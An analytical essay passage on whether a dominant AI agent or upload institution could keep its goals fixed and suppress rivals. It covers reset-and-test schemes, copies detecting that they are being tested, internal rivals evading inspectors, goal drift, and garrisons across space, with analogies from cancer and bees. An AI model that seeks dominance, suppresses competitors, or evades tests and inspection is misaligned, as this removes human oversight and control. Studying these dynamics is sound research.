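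A reset also erases whatever the copy has learned, which is a problem for jobs that take years. Forethought proposes that copies with less experience supervise those with more. One copy might research a question for a long time, while copies that have spent much less time on it approve each new idea or design. The supervisors could not judge every detail, but they might prevent anything catastrophic. They could also monitor the parts of the researcher's internal computation that reveal its goals. They might then notice a change in those goals without reading the argument that caused it, which could change their goals too.

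Someone also has to decide what the goal means in cases that nobody foresaw. We can no longer ask the people who wrote the Bible about new technology. An institution could store a mind that understands the institution's purpose, such as preserving democracy, and start a fresh copy whenever a hard question came up.

That copy would first have to learn about the case, and doing so might change its goals. Forethought therefore looks for signs that something has gone wrong. The informed copy may contradict a value that the original stated clearly. An uninformed copy may hear a fair summary of the informed copy's reasoning and conclude that the informed copy has broken a rule that should never be broken. The verdict may also depend on the order in which the copy heard the arguments, which the institution can check by briefing many fresh copies in different ways and comparing their answers.

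For complicated goals, Forethought tentatively favours having a central interpreter decide what the goal means. If every copy interpreted the goal for itself, parts of the institution might come to disagree and eventually fight. With a central interpreter, supervisors can ask whether a copy correctly predicts what the interpreter would say, which has a definite answer, and whether it wants to comply. Because a single interpreter would be a single point of failure, Forethought suggests having several and settling their disagreements before anyone acts.

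The institution would also test its copies repeatedly, for example by simulating a crisis in which a copy could do great damage. Testers at least as capable as the copy can spot any flaw in the simulation that would let it work out that it is being tested. To build a more capable system safely, the institution might improve it only slightly at a time and assign many testers to each new version. The information used in a test can corrupt the testers as well, so if any tester raises an alarm, the institution would reset all the testers along with the copy.

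Dominance makes all this easier, because an institution without serious competitors can forbid better but less trustworthy systems, use AI that is only about as capable as people, and spend years examining one design. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that such an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to. It knows of no credible objection to complete stability but can't show that it has identified every possible source of change. It also warns that resetting and testing minds in these ways could be seriously wrong if AI systems have morally important experiences.

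### Shulman's loyal copies

Carl Shulman, who later co-wrote Forethought's study, had already described an organisation of this kind in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). He considers uploads, the human minds on computers that also appear in Bostrom's argument. He calls a group of related uploads a "superorganism" if its members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

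Such a group would save one upload's state and run many copies of it through psychological tests and staged situations, while inspecting their software directly. If the copies proved loyal, the group could copy the saved state billions of times to staff an army, a police force and a bureaucracy. After each copy had worked for a short period, the group would delete it and start a fresh one, before experience could change the copy's values.

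The copies have to accept deletion, and Shulman thinks some people's views would allow this. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. Someone with this view might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death.

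Shulman expects competition to favour such groups because they would also be more productive. They could save a worker's state when it was freshest, copy it for each short task, and delete the copy before it got tired. Groups that distrust each other could also cooperate by appointing joint teams of inspectors to enforce a treaty, and resetting the inspectors regularly so that neither side learned the other's secrets. Shulman thinks this could eventually produce a singleton.

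The economist Robin Hanson (2011), in *Shulman On Superorgs*, doubts that sharing values is so easy. He reads Shulman as assuming that a mind's values fit in a small file that is easy to copy into every part of a large system. If values are instead mixed up with everything else a mind knows, then parts that adapt to different conditions may also develop different values, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work. Short-lived copies of one mind would also innovate less. Copies that specialise in different jobs may be impossible to merge, and the copy that is best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist.

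Most of these objections concern efficiency, and a dominant agent can tolerate some inefficiency, such as police that are less inventive than they could be. But if values are inseparable from knowledge, the agent can't update its knowledge without risking a change in its values, no matter how many resources it has.

### Correct learning

Forethought concedes this difficulty. Error correction ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly, but it doesn't prevent correct processing from changing an agent's goals. An agent must keep learning in order to act competently. People's values seem to consist of many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. If an AI system's goals take a similar form, new experiences might occasionally change them.

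Voting among copies helps only if they drift for different reasons. If three copies each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of drifting, the chance that at least two drift is about three in a trillion. But if a persuasive argument changes every copy that understands it, all three will vote for the new goal. Resetting them won't help for long if they need to understand the argument to do their work.

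An agent can also stop suppressing rivals without its goal changing. Suppose it destroys rival programs to protect conscious beings, and then discovers that many of the programs are conscious. It may stop destroying them because sparing them now serves its original goal. For suppression to be permanent, the agent's goal must therefore be stable and also justify suppression whatever the agent learns.

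Even if the agent's goals drift a good deal, it can keep suppressing rivals, since it will usually still want the resources they would take. It would stop only if its new goals made rivals welcome or irrelevant, or made the distant future unimportant. The larger danger may be that copies of the agent drift in different directions and become rivals to one another.

### Ontological crises

An agent's goals refer to things in the world, and the agent may discover that those things don't exist in the way it had supposed. This is called an ontological crisis, a problem Peter de Blanc wrote about in 2011 and Forethought considers especially difficult. An agent's ontology is the set of basic concepts it uses to describe the world.

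An agent might have the goal of destroying every program that copies itself without permission. Its picture of the world contains individual programs, each of which either copies itself or doesn't. Then it finds two programs that multiply by building each other, though neither copies itself. Later it finds a process spread over thousands of programs, whose overall pattern reproduces even though no single program does. The agent now describes the world in terms of patterns and processes, but its goal still refers to individual programs.

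In more formal terms, the goal is a function U that gives a value to each state of the world as the old picture describes it. The new picture has different states. To apply the old goal, the agent needs a translation T from new states to old ones, and it can then value a new state s at

U(T(s))

Many translations may give the same result in every case the agent has met and different results in the next one. The pair of programs may count as two harmless objects under one translation and as one forbidden replicator under another. Even if every bit of the stored goal is intact, it doesn't determine which translation is correct.

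Starting a fresh copy of the original mind may help, since it might know what its designers were worried about. It would probably recognise the pair of programs as the kind of thing they wanted to prevent. But the copy has to learn the new concepts before it can judge, and in a stranger case, copies that learn them differently may reach different conclusions.

Forethought suggests that an institution unable to settle such a question could choose an option that is clearly not catastrophic, even if it isn't the best one. It could also avoid the troublesome information in future, even if that meant halting progress in philosophy. If an agent that suppresses rivals can pause the processes it is unsure about, its safest option is probably to do so while it thinks, as it would after an uncertain alarm.

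### Whether careful agents lose

Keeping goals fixed may also put an agent at a disadvantage. Agents whose goals suit competition tend to gain resources, so competition influences which goals survive. A far-sighted agent with any other goal may be able to keep up by behaving exactly like the most competitive agent now and spending its gains on its own goal later, but this works only if its successors still share that goal, and making sure they do takes effort. An agent that is content for any of its successors to become powerful, whatever their goals, can skip that effort, try untested designs and send out colonies without worrying about their loyalty.

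Suppose a careless agent grows by 10 percent a year, and a careful one by 9 percent because it checks its successors. If they start at the same size, the careless agent and its descendants will be twice as large as the careful one and its descendants after 76 years, and about 9,000 times as large after 1,000 years.

The careless agent's original goal may not benefit. If 2 percent of the agent's resources pass each year to successors that want something else, the resources still serving the original goal grow by only 7.8 percent a year, more slowly than the careful agent's. Competition therefore favours some checking, until further checks use more resources than they save by preventing drift. That amount of checking probably would not ensure perfect loyalty, so goals would keep changing and competition would keep selecting among them. Carelessness also spreads this way only if successors inherit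 it, and a careless agent may well produce a careful successor.

Shulman describes a similar pressure among uploads. If a software change makes them more productive but might also alter their values, competition could force nearly everyone to adopt it. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), Joe Carlsmith looks for the hardest version of this problem, in which good values have a built-in competitive disadvantage.

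The argument is much weaker when no competitor exists. An agent that grows by 9 percent a year instead of 10 gives up some resources, but nobody overtakes it, so it can take as long as it likes to check each successor. Even a new rival growing at 10 percent would need about 1,500 years to catch up with an agent a million times its size. But a rival that doubled every week could close the same gap in about 20 weeks if the agent barely grew in the meantime, so the agent has to destroy fast-growing rivals early.

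Competition can still change the agent's goals before it becomes dominant. If several contenders are racing for dominance, the winner may be one that took risks with its successors' goals, and it may then preserve goals that nobody originally intended. Competition could also return among the agent's own parts, or among distant copies that can't supervise one another.

Stable goals and successful suppression therefore support each other. An agent with stable goals keeps destroying rivals, and the absence of rivals lets it keep its goals stable. If one rival escapes and grows large, the agent must either lose some of its advantage or check its successors less carefully.

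### Fixed goals and changing tactics

Intelligent rivals can learn to evade the agent's detectors and weapons, so the agent has to keep improving its tactics without changing its goals.

A capable AI system may not have a separate component for its goal that it could lock while the rest of its mind learned freely. Even if it did, locking that component would guarantee little if the agent's other concepts determine what the goal means. In the example of the two programs that build each other, the goal never changed, but it no longer applied to the case that mattered.

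The agent could instead keep much of what it learns outside its minds. A researcher that has worked for years on detecting hidden rivals can write down a new detection method, and fresh copies can test the method and use it. The agent can then reset the researcher without losing the discovery. This works well for tactics that a fresh copy can check by experiment, such as using a weapon on test rivals, but less well for strategic judgement, because a fresh copy may need much of the researcher's experience to tell good advice from bad.

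As tactics advance, the original mind may also become too limited to understand them, and the agent would then need a more capable successor. If each version approves only the next one, every upgrade carries a small chance of an undetected change in goals, and the risk adds up over many upgrades. The agent could instead have the original mind approve every upgrade, but that mind would understand less and less of what it was approving.

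The agent must also decide which of its commitments are goals and which are tactics. A rule such as "never let a program run without inspection" could be either. An agent that treats the rule as a goal will keep following it even after rivals learn to exploit the inspections, but if the rule is only a tactic, a copy with a clever enough argument can persuade the agent to make an exception.

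## Rivals that arise inside the agent

An agent large enough to watch a whole planet needs billions of parts, including programs, machines and copies of itself, and many of them must be able to multiply. Any of these could become an internal rival, a part that spreads at the expense of the whole. An internal rival has a head start over an outside one because it already runs on the agent's computers, may hold the agent's passwords, and resembles the agent's other parts.

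### Accidental attackers

Eugen Leitl raised this problem with Yudkowsky on a mailing list in 1998. Leitl expected the far future to contain a crowded ecology of competing programs. He thought a civilisation of identical copies would be highly unstable, because sooner or later some part of some clone "might grow frisky" and spread through the rest like a brush fire.

In Yudkowsky's restatement of the worry, an agent that tolerates any errors and has enough computing power, say 10³⁰ operations a second, will eventually produce a "voracious subprocess" through errors alone. The agent then needs internal defences, but errors can damage those too, and the whole system might turn into a larger version of Tierra, Ray's world of evolving parasites.

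Yudkowsky did not expect this to happen. He argued that the complexity of accidental attackers grows only as the logarithm of computing power, so the defences need to grow only that fast as well. He gave no derivation, but it is easy to reconstruct one. There are 2^k possible programs of k bits, so a random process produces any particular one about once in 2^k tries. With N tries, the longest particular program likely to turn up has about

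k = log₂ N

bits. For 10³⁰ tries that is about 100 bits, the length of a 12-letter word in a text file. An agent that made 10³⁰ tries every second for a billion years would raise the figure only to about 154.

The formula applies to one particular program, but many different programs may do the same job. Replicators in the BFF soup are 512 bits long, yet random sampling found one replicator in every 29 million programs, about the rate expected for one specific 25-bit program. At that rate, 10³⁰ tries would produce more than 10²² replicators. The logarithm limits how sophisticated accidental attackers can be, but they could still be extremely common.

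Errors also alter programs that already work, so an attacker doesn't have to arise from nothing. In a program of a billion bits, 10³⁰ tries are enough to test every possible three-bit change thousands of times. In Tierra, a single flipped bit produced a parasite. Encryption and fingerprints block most of these changes, but not errors that occur after a program has passed the check.

Selection is the most serious problem for the argument, because it can build complexity in small steps. Suppose an attacker needs 200 particular bits to beat the agent's defences. Getting all 200 right at once would take about 10⁶⁰ tries. But if evolution can reach the same design in ten steps of 20 bits, and each step helps the attacker multiply, each step takes only about a million tries. A lineage with a few million copies can make that many in one generation. The logarithm therefore limits accidental attackers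 only if the agent destroys them before they multiply much. If it destroys every lineage within 1,000 copyings, each lineage has about one chance in 1,000 of taking the next step.

Yudkowsky explicitly left out deliberate attack because he did not believe it would occur. At the time, he thought all sufficiently intelligent minds would arrive at the same objectively correct goals. According to Palladium, he gave up his early optimism about superintelligence in about 2003. If intelligent parts of an agent can disagree, one of them can write a million-bit attacker, which makes the logarithm irrelevant.

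Yudkowsky discussed whether a designer could hide a flaw from the agent, using an example from a Vernor Vinge novel. He guessed that a mind with 10⁷⁰ operations a second could not hide a flaw in a billion-byte design from a mind with 10⁴⁰, because any section the weaker mind could not understand would itself look suspicious. He admitted that he couldn't prove this. This way of detecting flaws also works only if the agent understands all its legitimate parts, which may not be true of an agent built from neural networks that it trained rather than designed.

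### Substrate-needs convergence

The philosopher Forrest Landry thinks accidental changes are enough to defeat any agent, however intelligent. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of essays on his theory, predicts that any self-sufficient AI will gradually evolve towards expanding itself. The substrate is the physical material the AI runs on. Landry's followers conclude that such an AI would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for biological life, since making silicon chips, for example, requires temperatures that would kill us.

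*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* sets out the argument in nine steps, of which the first six apply to any large agent:

1. No system can fully sense, predict or control its environment.
2. A system that repairs, upgrades or copies its parts will cause some effects that it did not foresee.
3. Some parts will therefore come to promote their own growth more than the system intended.
4. Selection favours those parts over parts that serve the original goals.
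5. Preventing this takes more control than any system can have.
6. Over time, the parts that are best at meeting their own needs replace the others.

Remmelt Ellen, who has worked with Landry to explain the theory, gives the parasite *Toxoplasma* as an analogy in *The convergent dynamic we missed*. Infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats, so cats eat them and the parasite reaches its next host. A few tiny cells can exploit the brain of a far more capable animal. Ellen also argues that any method of correcting errors leaves behind the harmful variants it can't detect, much as farmers weeding rice fields left the barnyard grass that looked like rice.

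Ellen and several readers agree that the whole argument depends on its fifth step. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* argues only that this step is plausible. It compares two kinds of system. We can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule because the molecules' movements average out. But we can't predict far ahead how three bodies will orbit one another, because small measurement errors keep growing. If an agent's effects on the world were more like the three bodies, the agent would keep losing track of those effects.

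However, the agent can prevent selection for an effect even if it can't predict that effect. Selection acts on an effect only if the effect changes how many copies of a part get made and the copies inherit its cause. Suppose a pump unintentionally warms the river beside it. If the agent builds every replacement from the same blueprint, the pumps will not evolve, whatever they do to the river. The agent has to control how its parts are copied, which is a much smaller job than controlling everything they do.

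The theory is more convincing for parts that learn. An agent will presumably make more copies of software that performs well. But it can judge performance only by some measurement, so its own quality control will also select for software that merely scores well.

Critics have also asked how long this would take. One reader of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* suspected that the argument works only because everything possible happens given infinite time. The argument's supporters deny this, and Ellen reports Landry's estimate that the process would destroy ecosystems worldwide in under 500 years. Ellen supports this timescale by arguing that machines could reuse existing code, copy software with very little physical work, and replace hardware in days or months.

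These are reasons to expect fast evolution, but they don't establish how strongly selection would favour the unwanted parts. Suppose one part in a million has a heritable quirk and the agent replaces all its parts every year. For the quirk to spread to half the parts in 500 years, parts with it must leave about 2.8 percent more copies each year than the others. With an advantage of 0.1 percent, it would take almost 14,000 years. If the agent rebuilt everything from protected originals once a century, even a quirk with the 2.8 percent advantage would reach only about 16 parts in a million before each rebuild.

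A commenter under Ellen's essay suggested a similar scheme, in which many copies constantly check one another's entire software and shut down any copy that has changed. Ellen replied that this works for flipped bits but not for more ambiguous problems, such as a neural network's false beliefs or the interactions of machines across a whole industry. The reply is fair, but it applies to parts that must keep what they learn, and an agent can choose to have few such parts.

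Another critic pointed out that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates by keeping backups and staying well within the systems' limits. A defender of the theory answered with the Boeing airliner that lost a door panel in flight, even though both Boeing and its regulator had procedures to prevent this. The example shows that control is imperfect, but the aircraft landed safely, so the backups worked. Small failures can take over an agent only if they copy themselves, which most engineering failures don't do. Missing bolts on one aircraft, for example, don't make bolts go missing on others.

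### Whether a rival only has to win once

In another online discussion of the theory, one participant suggested building an artificial immune system, an AI that supervises all the agent's other parts and prevents them from evolving. The participant granted that self-replication would normally prevail, because it needs just one success, whereas the immune system can't afford a single failure. With enough oversight, though, the immune system might stop self-replication from ever starting.

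The immune system has to stop every rival lineage, since it fails if even one escapes. But each lineage has to evade every inspection while it grows, because being caught once is enough to end it. Which of these matters more depends on how many lineages arise and whether one hidden design can evade every inspection.

Another participant listed four reasons cancer has not wiped out humanity: most cells never become cancerous, the immune system attacks many that do, doctors treat some of the rest, and a cancer that kills one person does not spread to others. A single agent lacks the last protection, so the participant thought it would need a perfect defence.

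An agent could recover some of that protection by dividing itself into compartments, so that a rival would have to take over several in quick succession. Suppose it has 1,000 compartments, each with a one in 1,000 chance per year of being taken over by an internal rival, and the others can isolate and rebuild a lost compartment within a day. The agent then loses about one compartment a year. If the losses are independent, two will be down at once about every 365 years, and three about every 270,000 years.

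Dividing the agent into compartments won't contain a rival that can exploit a flaw they all share. Giving the compartments different software would help, but the agent would have more designs to verify. The agent must also rebuild any compartment it loses from a tested original. If it instead let the most vigorous neighbour expand into the empty space, it would be selecting for compartments that are good at expanding.

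### Whether a large agent must split into factions

Wolf Tivy argues in his Palladium essay that a dominant agent would break up even without random errors. A large agent needs specialised parts, as a state needs an army, intelligence agencies and industries. It also has to try out competing plans when it doesn't know which is best. A civilisation might have to build both conventional factories and self-replicating nanotechnology on a large scale to compare them, and the two would then compete for space and resources. On this view, the parts come into conflict even if they share the same ultimate values.

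Tivy adds that factions normally cooperate because they face an outside enemy, and a dominant agent has none, so each of its parts can gain only at the expense of the others. Occasional wars between the parts would destroy every value that does not help to win them. A superintelligent ruler would either lose control as the parts learned to evade it, or try to manage so much of the conflict directly that its own mind became divided.

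His examples are all organisations of people, who have careers, families and loyalties that last for decades. An intelligence agency fights for its budget partly because its staff will benefit. Short-lived copies of the kind Shulman describes would not last long enough to benefit from a larger budget. Two teams of copies could build competing factories, compare the results and close the worse one without a fight. Tivy's argument is stronger for projects that need the same minds to keep learning for many years, since those minds have time to develop aims of their own.

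Cells in an animal's body cooperate for decades, whether or not outside enemies threaten the animal. *Multicellularity in animals* attributes this partly to how animals reproduce. An animal usually begins as one cell, so all its cells start out with nearly the same genes. Many animals also set aside a line of cells to produce eggs and sperm, so a selfish skin cell leaves no descendants in the next generation.

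However, these arrangements work by exposing selfish cells to competition among whole animals, which favours bodies that suppress internal conflict. An experiment with the slime mould *Dictyostelium* shows what can happen without competition among groups. When food runs out, these single-celled organisms join together, and some die to form a stalk that holds up the others. When researchers made selection act within groups, lineages that contributed less to the stalk spread, whereas in nature competition among groups holds them back.

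Tivy is right that having no competitors removes a force for unity, since no other agent exists to outcompete one that polices its parts poorly. The agent can still imitate animals' arrangements by starting every copy from one tested original and forbidding working parts from contributing to the next original. But only its own checks would enforce those rules.

Tivy also appeals to mathematics, including a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Researchers had hoped to make AI agents cooperate by letting each read the other's code and prove that the other would cooperate, and Tivy thinks results like Löb's are an obstacle to this. But Löb's theorem helps in this case. Let P be the statement that both agents cooperate, and suppose each agent cooperates if it finds a proof of P.

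1. If a proof of P exists, both agents can find it and will cooperate, so P is true.
2. The agents can follow this reasoning, so they can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
3. Löb's theorem states that anyone who can prove that sentence can also prove P.
4. The agents therefore find a proof of P, and both cooperate.

The theorem does prevent a consistent agent from being mathematically certain that its successor is trustworthy. The agent can't prove that everything it proves is true, so it also can't prove this about a successor that reasons the same way. But it could rely on strong evidence instead, and nothing in the theorem implies that the agent's parts will fight.

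### Tumours that the immune system holds in check

An immune system that attacks a tumour may destroy it (elimination), hold it at a constant size (equilibrium), or lose control of it (escape). In 2007, Catherine Koebel and colleagues published the strongest evidence for equilibrium.

In an experiment described in *A critical analysis of the tumour immunosurveillance controversy for 3-MCA-induced sarcomas* (Schreiber and Podack, 2009), researchers injected mice with 25 micrograms of a cancer-causing chemical and observed them for up to 200 days. In two groups with normal immune systems, 18 and 21 percent of the mice developed growing tumours. Including small lumps that had stopped growing raises these figures to 56 and 47 percent.

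The researchers then disabled part of the immune system in mice that seemed healthy. *Different evasion strategies in multiple myeloma* reports that tumours quickly appeared at the injection site in half of them. *Lessons from Cancer Immunoediting in Cutaneous Melanoma* reports that the same treatment changed nothing in mice that already lacked this part of the immune system. The immune system had therefore probably been holding the late tumours in check, rather than new ones happening to form at that time.

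Equilibrium can last a long time. Some tumours still grew when the researchers waited up to 400 days before disabling the immune system, according to LabOnline's *Editing cancer with the immune system*. *Immune System Fights Cancer to a Draw* describes two people who developed melanoma after receiving kidneys from the same donor. Doctors had treated the donor for melanoma 16 years earlier and believed the cancer was gone. The recipients' immune-suppressing drugs presumably let the hidden cells grow.

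Tumours that survive an immune attack are also harder to attack again. In the experiments reported in *A summary of two independent MCA induction immunoediting experiments*, researchers transplanted tumours into mice with normal immune systems. Tumours that had developed in normal mice, and so had already escaped one normal immune system, grew in 97 to 100 percent of cases. Tumours from mice with weak immune systems grew in only 30 to 64 percent.

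It is less clear whether the immune system reduces the number of tumours that form. A 1974 study by Osias Stutman found that normal mice developed tumours as often as mice without a working thymus, the organ in which T cells mature. Several later studies found fewer tumours in normal mice, but in those that compared doses, the difference disappeared at the highest dose. Schreiber and Podack warn that the studies are hard to compare because they used different doses, mouse strains and injection sites. One possible lesson is that an agent able to cope with a few internal rivals may fail when many appear at once.

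An agent could inspect its parts much more thoroughly than an immune system can. T cells recognise a tumour cell mainly by protein fragments on its surface and can't read its genes, but an agent could compare a part's whole program with the original. It could also destroy a computer and install a new one, whereas a body can't discard its liver to remove a few suspicious cells. According to WashU's *Immune system can drive cancers into dormant state*, one of Koebel's co-authors doubts that evolution shaped the immune system to fight cancer, because cancer mostly strikes people past the age of having children.

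Equilibrium counts as a failure of early eradication because the surviving cells still carry their mutations and can start growing again whenever the defence weakens.

### Why whales are not full of tumours

Across species, cancer rates rise little if at all with body size. Biologists call this Peto's paradox, after the epidemiologist Richard Peto. A large whale has roughly a thousand times as many cells as a person and can live at least as long. If each of its cells were as likely to become cancerous as a human cell, almost all large whales would die of cancer while young.

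Larger animals must have better defences, and a simple calculation shows that these need not be very much better. Suppose a cell becomes cancerous only if k independent safeguards all fail, and each fails in a fraction u of cells over a lifetime. In a body of N cells, the expected number of cancerous cells is

N × u^k

A person has about 10¹⁴ cells, according to *Animal Cell Differentiation Patterns Suppress Somatic Evolution*. If each safeguard fails independently in one cell in 1,000, only about one person in 10,000 would have a cell in which six safeguards all fail. An animal with a thousand times as many cells needs only a seventh safeguard to be equally safe. The number of safeguards needed grows as the logarithm of the number of cells, which is what Yudkowsky predicted for an agent's internal defences. Elephants have extra safeguards of a sort, with about 20 copies of a gene that makes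 damaged cells stop dividing or die, while humans inherit one copy from each parent.

The calculation has the same weakness as Yudkowsky's argument. If losing one safeguard makes a cell multiply into a clone of a million cells, the later failures have a million times as many chances to occur, which cancels the benefit of two safeguards. Bodies therefore also limit how far a damaged cell can multiply. In the lining of the gut, for example, most dividing cells are only a few divisions away from being shed, and any mutations they carry leave the body with them. An agent that resets its copies every day discards the changes they have accumulated in much the same way.

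### Cells that fail and cells that cheat

A body has to remove worn-out cells as well as cancerous ones. In *Intercellular competition and the inevitability of multicellular aging*, Nelson and Masel (2017) argue that it can't do both for ever. In their model, a cell's vigour is how well it functions, and its cooperation is how much of its output it devotes to the body. Mutations usually reduce one or the other. If cells compete for space, vigorous cells replace failing ones, but cells that stop cooperating also spread because they keep more of their output. Without competition, uncooperative cells can't spread, but failing cells accumulate.

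The model uses the Price equation with an extra term for mutation. When the number of cells is constant, the average vigour v and average cooperation c change in each step by

Δv = α Cov(v, f)/F + m_v

Δc = α Cov(c, f)/F + m_c

where α is the share of cells that compete, f is a cell's competitive ability, F is the average of f, and m_v and m_c are the effects of mutation. Both mutation terms are negative, because most mutations do harm. Vigorous cells compete better, so the first covariance is positive and competition can make up for lost vigour. Cooperative cells compete worse, so the second covariance is negative, and competition only speeds up the loss of cooperation.

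In their simulations, Nelson and Masel usually give a cell a one in 1,000 chance of losing vigour (failing) at each step and a one in 100,000 chance of losing cooperation (cheating). If a single mutation is enough and cells don't compete, half of them have failed after about 690 steps. In the case where cells compete, failing cells have a 10 percent disadvantage per step and cheating cells have a 10 percent advantage. Failing cells then stay at about 1 percent of the total while cheating cells are rare, but cheating cells make up half the body after about 100 steps.

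Nelson and Masel conclude that animals would age even if natural selection among them were perfect. They assume that a cell rarely loses both vigour and cooperation. If most uncooperative cells were also feeble, competition between cells could remove both kinds of damage.

*In the press this week* (Mitteldorf, 2017) objects that mutations in body cells contribute little to human ageing, and points instead to causes such as inflammation and loss of insulin sensitivity. Mitteldorf may be right that the model doesn't explain why people age, but the conflict it describes could still limit how long a body lasts once other causes of ageing are gone. *Extending the Lifespan of Multicellular Organisms via Periodic and Stochastic Intercellular Competition* presents a later model in which cells can extend an organism's life and delay cancer by alternating between competition and cooperation.

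A designed agent can avoid the double bind by replacing a failing part with a fresh copy of a protected original instead of a copy of a neighbouring part. This gives cheating parts no advantage. Bodies have no such store of originals, so they must replace lost cells with the descendants of other cells. The agent still has to protect the originals and the machinery that installs them.

Artificial systems wear out in ways similar to living ones. *Fisher Information and the Dynamics of Multicellular Ageing* cites earlier work in which networks of unreliable, interdependent parts, both living and engineered, aged and eventually collapsed. The usual remedy is repair and renewal, so an agent would also have to keep repairing its repair machinery.

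### How honeybees police one another

Honeybee colonies police their own members without a central authority. Workers don't normally mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which usually develop into males. Chemicals from the queen keep most workers from producing eggs. When some workers lay anyway, other workers eat most of the eggs.

The workers' family relationships help explain why. A worker's relatedness to her own son is 1/2, and to a son of the queen it is 1/4. If the queen has mated equally with n males, a worker's average relatedness to another worker's son is

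1/8 + 1/(4n)

If the queen has mated with ten males, a worker's relatedness to another worker's son is 0.15, less than her relatedness of 0.25 to a son of the queen. Each worker's genes therefore do best if she lays eggs herself but destroys the eggs of other workers. If all the workers do this, few of them succeed in reproducing. If the queen has mated with only one male, a worker's relatedness to another worker's son rises to 0.375, and this reason for destroying other workers' eggs disappears.

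Control over worker reproduction varies in strength among honeybees. *Reproductive parasitism by worker honey bees suppressed by queens* reports that workers contribute little to reproduction in European honeybees but quite a lot in African ones. Workers of the Cape honeybee evade control most successfully. *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees* reports that more than 99 percent of the eggs they lay without mating develop into females, compared with under 1 percent in other honeybees. A Cape worker can therefore produce near-copies of herself that can also lay eggs.

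One such lineage has become a parasite of a neighbouring subspecies. Its workers enter a colony, activate their ovaries and start producing queen-like chemicals. The real queen is soon gone, the parasites gradually take over, and the colony dies. *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* reports that the lineage descends from a single worker and has spread over about 275,000 square kilometres. Parasitic Cape workers have destroyed thousands of colonies a year since 1990, although host colonies have some resistance.

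The lineage can kill one colony after another and still survive because it has many colonies to move between, whereas a human cancer usually dies with its host. An agent's compartments would be equally vulnerable to a program that could move from one to the next before the agent isolated the first.

An agent could police its parts more directly than bees do. It can give its inspectors the goal of finding internal rivals, so it doesn't need to rely on family relationships. It can also require every order to carry a cryptographic signature that is practically impossible to forge, whereas bees rely on chemicals that a parasite can imitate. But a part that obtained the secret signing key could instruct the agent's factories to make more copies of itself.

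## Whether control can reach across space

Suppose a rival appears at a star 10 light years from the dominant agent's headquarters and doubles every year. The news takes ten years to reach headquarters, and an order to attack takes ten more to travel back. By then the rival has doubled 20 times and is about a million times as large. In general, while the messages travel, a rival d light years away with a doubling time of T years grows by a factor of

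2^(2d/T)

At 20 light years, the factor is about a trillion. The rival may run short of material before then, but by the time it does, it probably controls the whole star system.

If a rival doubles every year and the agent has 20 doublings in which to destroy it, the agent can direct forces by radio up to 10 light years away, provided they are already stationed near the rival. If it has to send them from headquarters at a tenth of the speed of light, the rival must be within 1.8 light years. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) notes that the Sun has no neighbouring star within three light years. An agent based at the Sun therefore could not protect even the nearest star by sending forces from headquarters. Against a rival that doubles every week, even radio orders are too slow beyond about 0.2 light years.

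The agent therefore needs a garrison at every star where a rival could grow, with weapons in place and authority to use them without asking permission. Headquarters can't correct a garrison's mistake, or learn that a garrison has turned against it, until years later. The galaxy has roughly 100 billion stars. If each star had one garrison, and each garrison had a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of turning disloyal, the agent would lose one about every ten years.

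Control at a distance thus depends on keeping copies loyal without help from the centre. Each garrison would need its own tested originals and inspectors. The agent might also station several independent garrisons at each star to check one another without delay. Forethought thinks distance is no obstacle in principle, because colonies with stable values can stay true to the original even if they never communicate. Their methods may diverge, but they can carry identical rules for settling any differences if they meet again.

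Distance also helps the defenders somewhat, because warnings travel at the speed of light and ships travel more slowly. A rival fleet moving at a tenth of light speed needs 1,000 years to reach a system 100 light years away. A warning arrives after 100 years, which leaves 900 to prepare. If the fleet moves at 99 percent of light speed, the warning arrives only about a year before the fleet.

### The dispute over self-copying probes

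An agent could hardly build 100 billion garrisons at home and ship them out, so it would send machines that copy themselves using local material. Those machines would themselves be replicators, and astronomers have argued since the early 1980s about whether anyone could keep such machines under control.

The physicist Frank Tipler started the argument in 1980 by claiming that alien civilisations do not exist. A self-copying probe would build more probes at each star it reached, and Wiley cites estimates that they could fill the galaxy in 4 million to 300 million years. The galaxy is billions of years old, so one probe launched long ago by a single civilisation would have been enough to bring probes to our solar system, but nobody has found any. The general puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens is called the Fermi paradox.

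Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that a prudent civilisation would never build such probes. Copying errors might produce a probe that attacked its makers, or one that ignored every limit on its reproduction and turned the galaxy into more probes. Tipler had conceded the danger in his original paper, but he thought engineers could deal with it because a designer, unlike evolution, has foresight and can build in restrictions that stop a faulty probe from reproducing.

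Sagan and Newman's solution also requires everyone to be prudent. In *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, Forgan (2019) objects that civilisations are rarely so united, and that with advanced enough technology a few individuals could launch a probe despite a ban. A civilisation that could reliably enforce the ban would already be close to a singleton.

Wiley defends Tipler with a comparison to cancer. Filling the galaxy with probes would take about 100 billion replications, one per star. A human body goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many, and many people never get cancer. Even if probes were no better protected than human cells, the chance of a runaway probe would be about 100,000 times smaller than one person's chance of cancer.

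This works for a single wave of exploration, but garrisons have to last. If each one rebuilt itself every 1,000 years for a billion years, they would copy themselves 100,000 trillion times in total, ten times the number of cell divisions in a human lifetime. At the error rate of human cells, a runaway garrison would be likely. The agent would need much better error correction, which engineers can provide.

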